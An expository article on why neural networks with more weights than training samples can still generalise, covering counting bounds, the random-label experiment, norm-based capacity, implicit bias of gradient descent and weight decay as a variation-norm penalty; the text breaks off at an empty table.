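# Why a neural network with more hidden units than training samples can still generalise: the role of implicit and explicit regularisation

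## The question of more hidden units than training samples

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training algorithm sets the weights by reducing the network's errors on examples with known answers. The aim is generalisation, meaning good predictions on examples not used in training. Classical statistics suggests that a model with more weights than training examples will memorise those examples and predict badly on new ones. Modern networks routinely have more weights than training examples, yet many of them predict well. The leading explanation is that the size of the weights matters more than their number, and that either a deliberate penalty or the training algorithm itself keeps them small.

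### The network and its errors

The simplest network in which the question arises has one hidden layer. Picture three columns of dots. The left column holds d input numbers, such as the brightness values of an image. The middle column holds H hidden units, and H is the network's width. The right column holds one output. A line runs from every input to every hidden unit and from every hidden unit to the output, and each line carries one weight. A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its line and adds up the products. It passes the sum on if the sum is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. A unit with this rule is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The whole network computes

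f(x) = Σₕ vₕ · max(0, ⟨uₕ, x⟩), with h running from 1 to H,

where uₕ is the list of d weights coming into unit h, vₕ is its outgoing weight, and ⟨uₕ, x⟩ is the sum of products. Each unit brings d + 1 weights, so the network has H(d + 1) of them. With k outputs, one for each class, the count is H(d + k).

The training error is the share of the n training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A network interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including any wrong labels. Its training error is then zero, so its generalisation gap equals its test error. The puzzle took its present form in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014), where Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro widened a network beyond the size needed to interpolate and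 saw its test error keep falling.

Many different settings of the weights can fit the same data, and regularisation is whatever favours some of them over others. Explicit regularisation is a term or constraint added to training to favour simpler solutions, usually weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. Implicit regularisation comes from the training algorithm itself, without any added term or constraint. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, describe it as a by-product of the optimisation method. For example, suppose a model has two weights and fits the data whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98) all fit. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, which here changes both weights equally. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of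 squared weights, even though training included no penalty on large weights.

### Why counting weights suggests failure

The textbook account is the bias-variance trade-off. A model with too few weights cannot follow the true pattern, and the resulting error is called bias. A model with too many also fits the accidents of its particular sample, so a different sample would have produced a noticeably different model. This is called variance. As *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes it, test error then traces a U as the model grows, and good practice means choosing the size at which test error is lowest.

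Learning theory backs this picture with bounds, and the simplest of them shows where the number of weights comes in. Take a single network that someone fixed before seeing any data. Its training error is an average over n independent examples, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this average misses the true error by more than ε to 2·exp(−2nε²). Training, however, chooses the network after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to cover every network that training might have chosen. Adding up the failure probabilities of M candidates gives the result that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives: with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate has a gap of at most

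√[(ln 2M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

If a computer stores each of W weights in 32 bits, there are at most M = 2^(32W) networks. The logarithm of M is then proportional to W, and the bound grows like √(W/n).

With d = 100 inputs, H = 1,000,000 hidden units and a single output, a network of this kind has 101 million weights, or 2,020 for each of n = 50,000 training examples. The bound on the gap is then about 150, which is uninformative because error rates lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 112 billion examples.

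The standard refinement of the crude counting argument counts labellings instead of networks, but the resulting bound still grows with the number of weights. The bound uses the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot separate any four points in every way. For ReLU networks with L layers and W weights, Bartlett, Harvey and Liaw (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension is at most of order W·L·log W and exhibited networks that nearly reach this bound. Baum and Haussler (1988), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, had already derived sample sizes for networks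 of threshold units that grew at least as fast as the number of weights.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct d-dimensional inputs. For n = 50,000 and d = 100, this takes 100,100 weights. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each of n hidden units a threshold just below one of the projected points. The lowest point activates only the first unit, the next point activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore choose the outgoing weights in order, each correcting the output at its own point without changing the output at earlier points. Because the construction uses one hidden unit per sample, a network with at least as many hidden units as samples can fit any labels, provided that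 each unit has an adjustable threshold (a constant input supplies one).

The number of weights is only a rough guide to capacity. The family sign(sin(ax)), for example, has one adjustable number, a, but an infinite VC dimension. A network can also generalise when the theory gives only an empty bound. The theory's guarantees hold for every possible source of data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a method can do well on particular sources without such a guarantee. Parameter counting does not explain why it does well on them.

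### The random-label experiment

The classical account could still hold if training only ever reaches a small part of what the architecture can express, so that the effective capacity is modest. Zhang and colleagues tested this using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so that nothing in the images helped to predict the labels. They then trained standard networks on the true and on the random labels, with the same optimiser settings and no explicit regularisation.

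| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

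All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. They fitted the training set almost as completely on random labels, but their test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. A larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes.

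Training error stayed low on random labels, so the networks that training can reach do not form a small class. The small Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones, with the same architecture, number of weights and optimiser. A quantity that has the same value in both cases cannot explain this difference, which rules out the number of weights and the VC dimension. It also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how far the trained model can change when one example changes, because its definition does not depend on how the labels relate to the images.

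The experiment also weakens the idea that explicit penalties alone explain generalisation. Weight decay alone moved the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%. The paper concludes that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalisation error. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but regularisation mattered much more on ImageNet, where switching off data augmentation, dropout and weight decay together cut test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. AlexNet with weight decay was also an exception in failing to fit random labels, so a penalty can sometimes prevent memorisation.

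The single-hidden-layer network is limited evidence on this question because it had only 512 hidden units for 50,000 training images. It was overparametrised in the sense that it had more weights than samples, about 24 per image.

What remains open is everything that can differ between two trained copies of one architecture, above all the weights themselves.

### Norm, margin and Rademacher complexity

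A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the weights (3, 4) have norm 5.

The margin measures how decisively a network classifies its training data. If an image of a cat scores 2.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for the next best label, the difference is 1.5, and the margin is the smallest such difference over the training set. A classifier's norm means little on its own and should be measured relative to the margin. Multiplying every weight of the two-layer network by 10 multiplies every score by 100 without changing any prediction. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that training on the usual classification loss also pushes the weights towards infinity once the fit is perfect, so the raw norm mostly reflects how long training ran.

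Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random noise. Each training input is given a random plus or minus sign, and the complexity is the agreement between these signs and the best-matching function in the class, averaged over many draws of the signs. A class with one fixed function scores 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected value of the largest gap in a class is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of its losses. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their random-label experiments that the complexity of their unrestricted networks must be close to 1, which again makes the bound uninformative.

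If the class contains only functions of small norm, its capacity can be bounded without counting parameters. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) gives a capacity of B² for linear predictors with norm at most B, on inputs of standard size, and a bound on the excess error of order √(B²/n). With B = 10 and n = 50,000, that is about 0.045, regardless of the input dimension. Bartlett extended this idea to neural networks in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* (1996). He limited the total magnitude of the weights entering each unit and obtained error bounds that do not depend on the number of hidden units. His units were sigmoids, which have bounded output, but comparable width-independent bounds exist for ReLU networks.

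### The claim in three parts

Neyshabur and colleagues suggested in 2014 that wide networks succeed because the data admit a good fit with small overall norm and because optimisation leads towards such a fit. The 2017 paper turned the suggestion into requirements that any proposed measure of complexity has to meet. Applied to norms, they make a claim with three parts:

1. A norm can replace size as the measure of capacity: functions of small norm have a small generalisation gap, however many hidden units they use.
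2. The true function, the one that generates the labels, has a small norm.
3. Something in training, whether an explicit penalty or the algorithm itself, keeps the norm of the learned function small.

When all three conditions hold and the labels contain no errors, the conclusion has a short proof, which Bartlett and colleagues give in their 2021 survey. Suppose the true function has norm r and training returns the interpolating function of smallest norm. The true function also fits the data, so the learned function has norm at most r. It therefore belongs to a class whose Rademacher complexity shrinks as the number of training samples n grows, and its test error goes to zero. The proof doesn't depend on the network's width, but it does require all three conditions.

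Early measurements supported the idea that a network needs larger weight norms to memorise labels than to learn a real pattern. Neyshabur and colleagues (2017) trained one architecture on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels. Four norms, each measured relative to the margin, were always higher for random labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew.

Zhang and colleagues found a partial counterexample when they fitted the MNIST handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm kernel method. The norm was about 220 and the test error was 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. The two norms refer to different features, so they are not directly comparable, and the result does not contradict the claim for a fixed architecture. But it does show that comparing raw norms is a poor way to choose between architectures.

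A deeper objection, from Sterkenburg and colleagues, is that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas the newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the one function that training finds, and no theorem links that kind of simplicity to generalisation. When labels are clean, the objection seems too strong for explanations based on norms, because a limit on the norm defines a class of functions, and that class has a generalisation bound. The objection is much more convincing when labels are noisy.

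### Extra width and fitted noise

Two claims about overparametrisation are often made together but need separate evidence. The first is that adding hidden units beyond those needed for a perfect fit does not increase test error. The second is that a network can fit noise, reproducing wrong training labels exactly, and still predict nearly as well as possible. A wide network with strong weight decay may support the first claim without testing the second, because the penalty can stop it from fitting the wrong labels. Harm from noise also does not have to grow with width. In double descent, test error peaks near the size at which exact fitting first becomes possible and falls again in larger models.

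Suppose there are two classes and one label in ten is wrong at random, in both the training and test data. Even the best possible predictor then has a test error of 10%. An interpolating network fits every training label, so its training error is zero and the gap between its test and training error is at least 10 percentage points, however large the number of training samples n becomes. No valid upper bound on the gap can be smaller than that. The network may still be close to the best possible predictor, but bounding the gap cannot prove it. Any proof has to use more information about the inputs, such as how their variation is spread over different directions.

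Widening a network trained on correctly labelled images tests only whether extra width does harm. Testing whether fitting noise does harm requires training on wrong labels and comparing a network that fits them with one that does not.

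## Widening a network on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and varied the number of units, H. They shrank the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 100 pixels, so each hidden unit adds 110 weights, 100 from the inputs and ten to the class outputs. They trained on 50,000 MNIST images and 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, and kept another 10,000 from each dataset as a validation set for early stopping.

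Training used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the best direction for each step from a small random batch of examples, here 100 images. Momentum carried part of each step over into the next. The step size started at 0.1 and shrank by 1% after every pass through the data. There was no weight decay or other penalty, and training ran until it converged.

Larger weights can always reduce the usual cross-entropy loss a little further, so they altered the loss to make zero reachable. The altered loss matches the usual one until the correct label's score leads every other score by 11, and it reaches exactly zero at a lead of 13. A network with zero loss had therefore reached a global minimum, meaning that no other weights could fit the training data better.

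On MNIST, a network with 32 hidden units reached zero training error with 3,520 weights, about one for every 14 training images. More units cannot lower the training error further, so on the classical account test error should rise from this point. Instead, it kept falling on both datasets, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training images, which happens at 455 units on MNIST. Having more hidden units than training images would take over 50,000 units. The paper reports test errors only as curves, which show the direction of the change but not its exact size.

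### Smaller training sets, rewritten labels and label noise

Neyshabur and colleagues repeated the experiment with only 2,000 training images from each dataset and averaged the results over five runs. A network with 19 hidden units already has more weights than there are training images, yet larger networks still had lower test error.

The researchers tested whether larger networks did better only because they could represent the true pattern more closely. They trained a network with 4 hidden units on MNIST, and one with 16 on CIFAR-10, using all the training, validation and test images. They then changed the labels that each small network got wrong to match its predictions, so any network at least as large could represent the new labels without error. Test error on the relabelled data still fell as networks widened beyond the size at which training error reached zero. Since all the networks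 past that point fitted the training data perfectly, the wider ones must have learned better functions among those that fit.

Next, they randomly changed 5% of these rewritten labels, the equivalent of 100 images in a training set of 2,000. A wide network can easily memorise 100 wrong labels, and if memorising them did more damage in wider networks, test error should have risen with width. The researchers saw no significant overfitting, and test error again fell as networks grew past the width needed to fit the training labels exactly. This supports the claim that extra width is harmless, but only at low noise levels. Later experiments with ResNet-18 used much more noise.

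Two further experiments tested possible causes. Adding weight decay, with its strength tuned on the validation set, reduced test error only slightly, and larger networks still did better. This is consistent with training already keeping the weights small, but also with their size hardly mattering. Replacing SGD with conjugate gradient, which uses the whole training set at every step, gave almost identical results, so the randomness of SGD's batches is probably not the reason training favours good solutions. Both methods still start from random weights and improve them step by step, and either of these could be the reason.

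Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure any norm in this experiment, so the results did not establish their suggestion that training favours small norms. The sweep is good evidence that the number of hidden units does not control generalisation here, but much weaker evidence about what does. Norm measurements on networks of increasing width followed from 2017 onwards.

### The analogy with matrix factorisation

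The case for norms came instead from a simpler model, in which each hidden unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, even when the sum is negative. The whole network then multiplies its input by a single matrix, W = VUᵀ, where U holds the incoming weights and V the outgoing ones, each with one column per hidden unit. The number of hidden units, H, is the inner dimension of this product, so the rank of W (its number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed H.

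One can instead leave H free and limit the size of the two factors. This amounts to limiting the trace norm of W, also called the nuclear norm:

‖W‖ₜᵣ = min ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), over all U and V with VUᵀ = W,

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The trace norm also equals the sum of the singular values of W, which measure the strengths of its independent components.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 in three known entries, and the task is to predict the fourth, x.

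| Value of x | Rank | Trace norm |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.00 |

With one hidden unit, only x = 1 is consistent with the known entries. With two or more, every value of x is consistent, so the inner dimension no longer determines x. Minimising the trace norm still gives x = 1. A single hidden unit produces this matrix with all four weights equal to 1, and half the sum of squares is then 2. Two hidden units can produce it with all eight weights equal to about 0.71, and half the sum of squares is again 2. Adding hidden units changes neither the matrix with the smallest trace norm nor the value of that norm.

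A matrix can have a low trace norm without having a low rank. A 10 × 10 matrix with 0.1 along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has the highest possible rank, 10, but a trace norm of only 1. Neyshabur and colleagues argue that many real datasets are simple in this way, with many factors that each have a limited influence.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn every function that a small ReLU network can represent, even by training a much larger network. The existence of a small network that fits the data therefore does not explain why training succeeds. The analogy with matrix factorisation suggests an explanation. Limiting the rank of a factorisation creates many local minima, where local search gets stuck. The trace norm is convex, and with a penalty on the factors and a large enough inner dimension, local search can reach the global minimum.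 Width is then a computational choice, and increasing it usually improves predictions because the model comes closer to an ideal one with unlimited width and bounded norm. The 2014 paper suggests that ReLU networks behave in the same way, and includes a theorem relating weight decay to such an infinite network. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, describes the goal as models of bounded norm whose capacity does not depend on the number of hidden units.

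### Does training without a penalty find a small trace norm?

The results on the trace norm assume that something limits it, but the 2014 networks had no penalty to do so. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tested whether gradient descent alone keeps the trace norm small. In one experiment, they used 300 random measurements to recover a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank 2, which has 1,275 free entries. They wrote the matrix as UUᵀ with a full 50 × 50 factor U, which leaves the rank unrestricted. With small steps and a starting point close to zero, gradient descent on U recovered the matrix well, and the solution's trace norm was almost the smallest possible for a matrix that fits the measurements. They conjectured that the solution reaches this minimum exactly in the limit of tiny steps and a tiny starting point, and proved it for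 measurement matrices that commute (those whose product is the same in any order).

The general conjecture is false. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, constructed a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries. Its two natural completions are a rank-2 matrix with a trace norm of 400, the smallest possible, and a rank-1 matrix with a trace norm of 20,002. Gradient descent with very small steps finds the rank-1 matrix if it starts close enough to zero.

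This happens because each component of the matrix grows exponentially near zero, at a rate that depends on its strength. If the target has components of strength 2 and 1 and all its entries are known, the stronger component emerges in about half the time. The matrix therefore has rank close to 1 early in training, and training stops there if that matrix can fit the data. Otherwise a second component grows, and so on. Li and colleagues proved that training follows this sequence under certain technical assumptions.

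Razin and Cohen proved in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) that in some matrix completion problems, with probability at least one half over the random initialisation, every norm grows without limit during training while the rank falls towards its minimum. Zhao therefore treats the trace-norm conjecture as false in general, but still holds that training is biased towards low rank. According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), theory can so far explain this bias only in part.

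The suggestion that training leads to a small overall norm is therefore not exactly right, even in the linear model that inspired it. Minimising rank and minimising trace norm often give the same matrix, as in the 2 × 2 example, but when they give different ones, training from a tiny starting point can lead to the one with lower rank. This does not affect the case for explicit penalties, because a penalty on the factors limits the trace norm directly.

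### Repetitions in 2026

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, repeated the MNIST sweep with 2 to 10,000 hidden units and training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images. They used the optimiser AdamW on the whole training set at each step, with no explicit regularisation. Ten or fewer units were enough to fit every training set exactly. Beyond that, test error fell steadily with width at all four sizes, and it fell faster with more data. These runs directly test networks with more hidden units than samples, since the widest network had 100 times as many units as images for the smallest training set and 10 times as many for the next. Test error fell without random batches, which agrees with the earlier conjugate gradient result.

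The same paper also tested width on the Diabetes dataset, a regression task with ten inputs. Among overfitted networks with one hidden layer, the average error fell from 0.274 with 1,000 units to 0.225 with 20,000. Networks chosen by their validation error, without requiring them to overfit, had an error of about 0.10 at every width. Even the widest overfitted networks therefore had more than twice the error of networks whose training stopped before they overfitted.

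A second repetition at first seems to contradict the 2014 result. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. Test error fell between about 50 and 1,000 hidden units but rose again in much wider networks. However, they had also cut the learning rate (the step size) from 0.01 to 0.001 for networks with more than 2,000 units, so width was not the only thing that changed. They then retrained a network with 5,000 units under several settings:

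| Passes through the data | Test loss at learning rate 0.01 | Test loss at learning rate 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.523 |
| 40,000 | – | 0.515 |
| 100,000 | – | 0.497 |

At the original learning rate the rise disappeared. Training 25 times longer at the lower rate barely helped. All four runs used the same width and training images and reached a training loss of zero to three decimal places, but their test losses differed by a factor of about eleven. This is clearer evidence for implicit regularisation than the width sweep, because changing only an optimiser setting led to a much better solution. It also limits the 2014 finding, since only some of the training procedures that fit the data make a wide network generalise well.

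Kim and colleagues also trained networks of 4,000 to 8,000 units in which they adjusted only the outgoing weights and left the incoming ones fixed at random values. These networks also reached zero training error, but their test errors were very large. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the hidden units, which computed random features unrelated to the digits. Starting the outgoing weights at random values instead of zero may also have contributed. In the earlier example of two weights that must sum to 2, gradient descent from (10, 0) instead of (0, 0) ends at (6, −4). This solution fits the data but keeps the initial difference of 10 between the weights, because the data constrain only their sum.

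## Weight decay on a network wider than its training set

Weight decay would remove that leftover difference between the two weights, because the data fix only their sum and the penalty shrinks the rest. With a small penalty, gradient descent ends near (1, 1) from any starting point. The effect on a ReLU network is harder to work out, since the network's output depends on products of incoming and outgoing weights. Neyshabur and colleagues derived it for networks with one hidden layer in their 2014 paper.

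### From squared weights to the variation norm

Training a single-output network with weight decay on both layers means minimising

Σᵢ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + (λ/2) · Σₕ (‖uₕ‖² + vₕ²),

where i runs over the n training samples, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖uₕ‖ is the length (the Euclidean norm) of the weights coming into unit h.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the change. The network still computes the same function, but the penalty changes. Ignoring λ, a unit with incoming weights of norm 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 has a penalty of ½(4² + 1²) = 8.5. Rescaling both to 2 reduces the penalty to ½(2² + 2²) = 4.

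No other rescaling costs less. For incoming length a and outgoing size b, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means gives ½(a² + b²) ≥ ab, because the two sides differ by ½(a − b)². They are equal when a = b, and rescaling never changes the product ab. At a minimum of the objective every unit is therefore balanced, with a = b, and the penalty is λ times

Σₕ ‖uₕ‖ · |vₕ|.

The variation norm of a function is the smallest value of this sum over all networks that compute the function. Weight decay on both layers therefore penalises the variation norm, and a given λ has the same effect as some upper limit B on that norm. The same argument holds for networks with several outputs, with |vₕ| replaced by the length of each unit's vector of outgoing weights.

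This penalty does not depend on how many units the function is split across. Splitting the balanced unit above into 100 copies that point in the same direction, each with incoming length 0.2 and outgoing weight 0.2, leaves the function unchanged. Each copy adds 0.04 to the penalty, so the total is still 4. Splitting would reduce the penalty if the incoming weights had a fixed length of 1 and only the squares of the outgoing weights were penalised. The same split would then replace one outgoing weight of 4 with 100 weights of 0.04, and the sum of squares would fall from 16 to 0.16. Penalising both layers makes the penalty a sum of products instead of a sum of squares, so spreading a function over more units does not reduce it.

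The sum measured in a trained network can exceed the variation norm of its function. For example, if two units have the same incoming weights but outgoing weights of 1 and −1, their contributions to the function cancel, yet both add to the sum. Minimising the penalised objective removes this excess.

### At most n + 1 hidden units

Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues (2007) proved in *L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* that penalties on absolute values still give sparse solutions when there are infinitely many features to choose from. Neyshabur and colleagues applied this result to an ideal network with an unlimited number of hidden units available, and found that some optimum always uses at most n + 1 of them.

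The proof rests on a geometric picture. The training loss depends on the network only through its n predictions, which together form one point in n-dimensional space. A hidden unit with incoming weights u of length 1 also gives a point there,

a(u) = (max(0, ⟨u, x₁⟩), …, max(0, ⟨u, xₙ⟩)).

A network with total penalty B predicts B times a weighted average of such points and their negatives. The predictions available with a penalty of at most B therefore fill the convex hull of these points and their negatives (the smallest convex shape that contains them all), enlarged B times. In a plane, every point of a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. Carathéodory's theorem extends this to n dimensions, where n + 1 points are enough. So for any network, however wide, there is one with at most n + 1 hidden units that makes the same predictions on the training inputs with no greater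 penalty.

Keeping the n training predictions and the total penalty fixed imposes n + 1 equations on the outgoing weights. If there are more than n + 1 hidden units, the outgoing weights can be changed together while still satisfying every equation. Continuing this change eventually brings one weight to zero, so its unit can be removed. Repeating the process leaves at most n + 1 units. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) reduces this number to n by using a version of Carathéodory's theorem for cones.

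For two training inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the smallest weight-decay penalty that allows an exact fit depends on the labels. If both labels are 1, the minimum is √2, about 1.41, and a single unit whose weight vector points halfway between the inputs achieves it. If the labels are 1 and −1, the minimum is 2 and requires one unit per input. A network with a million hidden units cannot fit either pair of labels with a smaller penalty.

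Once the number of hidden units H exceeds the number of training samples n, the network with weight decay is equivalent to the ideal network with unlimited units, and adding units does not lower the minimum of the penalised problem. The random-label construction in Zhang and colleagues' paper also used n units, but to fit any labels regardless of the size of the weight penalty, whereas here about n units are enough to fit them with the smallest penalty. There may be several optimal functions, because a replacement network matches the original only on the training inputs and can differ elsewhere.

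### A convex version of the same problem

The objective is not convex in the weights, so gradient descent could get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, rewrote the training problem as a convex one with finitely many variables, in which every local minimum is global.

Their starting point is that a hidden unit is linear on the training inputs that activate it and zero on the rest. Each direction of the incoming weights gives a pattern of active and inactive inputs, and n inputs allow only a finite number P of patterns. For each pattern, Pilanci and Ergen introduce two lists of d weights, pᵢ for units with positive outgoing weights and qᵢ for units with negative ones. The predictions are then

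Σᵢ DᵢX(pᵢ − qᵢ), with i running from 1 to P,

where X holds one training input per row and Dᵢ sets the rows of inactive inputs to zero. The penalty is λ Σᵢ (‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖), and linear constraints force each list to produce its own pattern.

The minimum equals that of the network with weight decay if the network is wide enough, and n + 1 hidden units are always enough. A solution converts directly into a network, with each non-zero pᵢ becoming a hidden unit that has incoming weights pᵢ/√‖pᵢ‖ and outgoing weight √‖pᵢ‖. Both have norm √‖pᵢ‖, which is the condition for equality in the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality.

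The number of patterns makes the problem hard. For 1,000 inputs in two dimensions there are at most 2,000 patterns, but in ten dimensions the limit is about 5 × 10²¹. The computing time is polynomial in the number of inputs n when the dimension d is fixed, but exponential in d. No algorithm can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP, even for networks with two hidden units. *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) describes exact training algorithms as often intractable in practice. Pilanci and Ergen solved a smaller problem using a random sample of patterns, which often gave better solutions than ordinary training.

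With squared loss, the penalised optimum does not fit the labels exactly. In the example with two labels of 1, a penalty of λ = 0.1 on half the squared error gives predictions of about 0.93. As λ tends to zero, the solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest variation norm. Even a weak penalty therefore selects among the many exact fits. For networks with one-dimensional inputs, *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) derives all the optimal weights in closed form and finds that the penalty greatly restricts them.

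### An error bound without the width

The variation norm also limits the generalisation gap. Consider all functions with variation norm at most B, on inputs of length at most R. Their Rademacher complexity is the average, over random signs τ₁, …, τₙ, of the largest value of

(1/n) · |Σᵢ τᵢ f(xᵢ)|.

The derivation, which follows Bach, has three steps.

1. **From networks to single units.** Each function is B times a weighted average of units with incoming length 1 and their negatives. A weighted average cannot match the signs better than its best member does, so the largest value for the whole class is B times the largest value for a single unit. The number of units disappears at this step.
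2. **From ReLU units to linear functions.** A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, and a standard contraction inequality shows that removing it cannot lower the average. Outgoing weights can be positive or negative, and allowing for both costs a factor of 2.
3. **From linear functions to lengths.** Among incoming weights u of length 1, the best match for the signs points along Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ, and its score is the length of that sum divided by n. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms in the squared length average to zero. The squared length is then at most nR² on average, and the length at most R√n.

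Together these steps give a Rademacher complexity of at most

2BR/√n.

With B = 10, R = 1 and n = 50,000, the complexity is about 0.09 at any width. Suppose the two classes are labelled 1 and −1, and every training output is at least 1 in the direction of its label. The expected test error is then at most twice the complexity, or about 18%. Lowering this norm-based bound on the error to 10% takes 160,000 examples. For a network with a million hidden units, a bound based on the number of weights would require 112 billion.

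The input dimension d does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through R. If each input number lies between −1 and 1, an input of 100 numbers can have length 10, which makes the bound ten times larger than for inputs of length 1 with the same B.

Error bounds of this kind began with sigmoid networks. In *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, Bartlett (1998) limits the total size of each unit's weights to A. For a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and n training samples, the misclassification probability is at most an error estimate from the training set plus a term of order A³√((log d)/n), leaving out further logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and n = 50,000, and ignoring constants, this term is about 0.08 for A = 2 but 9.6 for A = 10, so the bound is useful only when the weights are small.

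Bartlett's proof also shows why width does not matter, using an argument attributed to Bernard Maurey that approximates the whole network with a small random sample of its units. If we draw k ReLU units, each with probability proportional to its share of the variation norm B, and average them with the right signs and scale, the result typically differs from the full network by at most BR/√k. With B = 10 and R = 1, a sample of 10,000 units brings this bound down to 0.1, so even a network with a million hidden units is close to one with 10,000.

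### Labels that require a large norm

The bound becomes useless when fitting the data requires B to grow like √n, as it does for random labels. A function that fits labels of 1 and −1 exactly has a score of 1. Functions with variation norm at most B reach an average score of at most 2BR/√n on random signs. Fitting typical random labels therefore requires B to be at least about √n/(2R), which is 112 for 50,000 inputs of length 1. At that value of B, the complexity bound is 1 and the bound on the gap is 2.

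A network does not need many hidden units to memorise in this way. Suppose the 50,000 inputs are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Two hidden units can then fit any labels, one for the positive examples and one for the negative. For random labels, no narrower network would work, but the variation norm is about √(2n), or 316, which is far too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

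The same argument applies, with a smaller constant, when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. An interpolating network must then have a norm that grows like √n, however simple the true function is. Weight decay avoids this by leaving some wrong labels unfitted. Gerbelot and colleagues set out the general guarantee for penalised learning in their lectures. The learned function's excess error over the best available function depends on the capacity of the class of functions no more complex than that best one, whether or not the labels contain noise. If one label in ten is wrong and the true function has a small variation norm, a well-chosen λ can therefore bring the test error close to the unavoidable 10%. The theorem does not give that λ, so in practice one has to choose it with a validation set.

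### Targets with a small variation norm

The bound is useful only if a function with a small variation norm predicts well, which depends on the data. The simplest case is a linear function ⟨w, x⟩. Two ReLU units can compute it as max(0, ⟨w, x⟩) − max(0, ⟨−w, x⟩), so its variation norm is at most 2‖w‖ in any dimension. Bach shows that the norm of a smooth function of a single projection ⟨w, x⟩ also does not depend on the number of inputs. If the target depends on s projections, the relevant dimension is s, even if the network must learn the projections from the data.

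For a general function of many inputs, a small norm is a much stronger requirement. Bach's condition for a finite norm is that all derivatives exist and are bounded up to an order of about half the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, this means derivatives up to order 52. A less smooth function can still be approximated, but the norm has to grow as the approximation improves.

Bach combines these results with the width-free bound to show how quickly the excess error falls as n grows:

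| Target | Bound shrinks like | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
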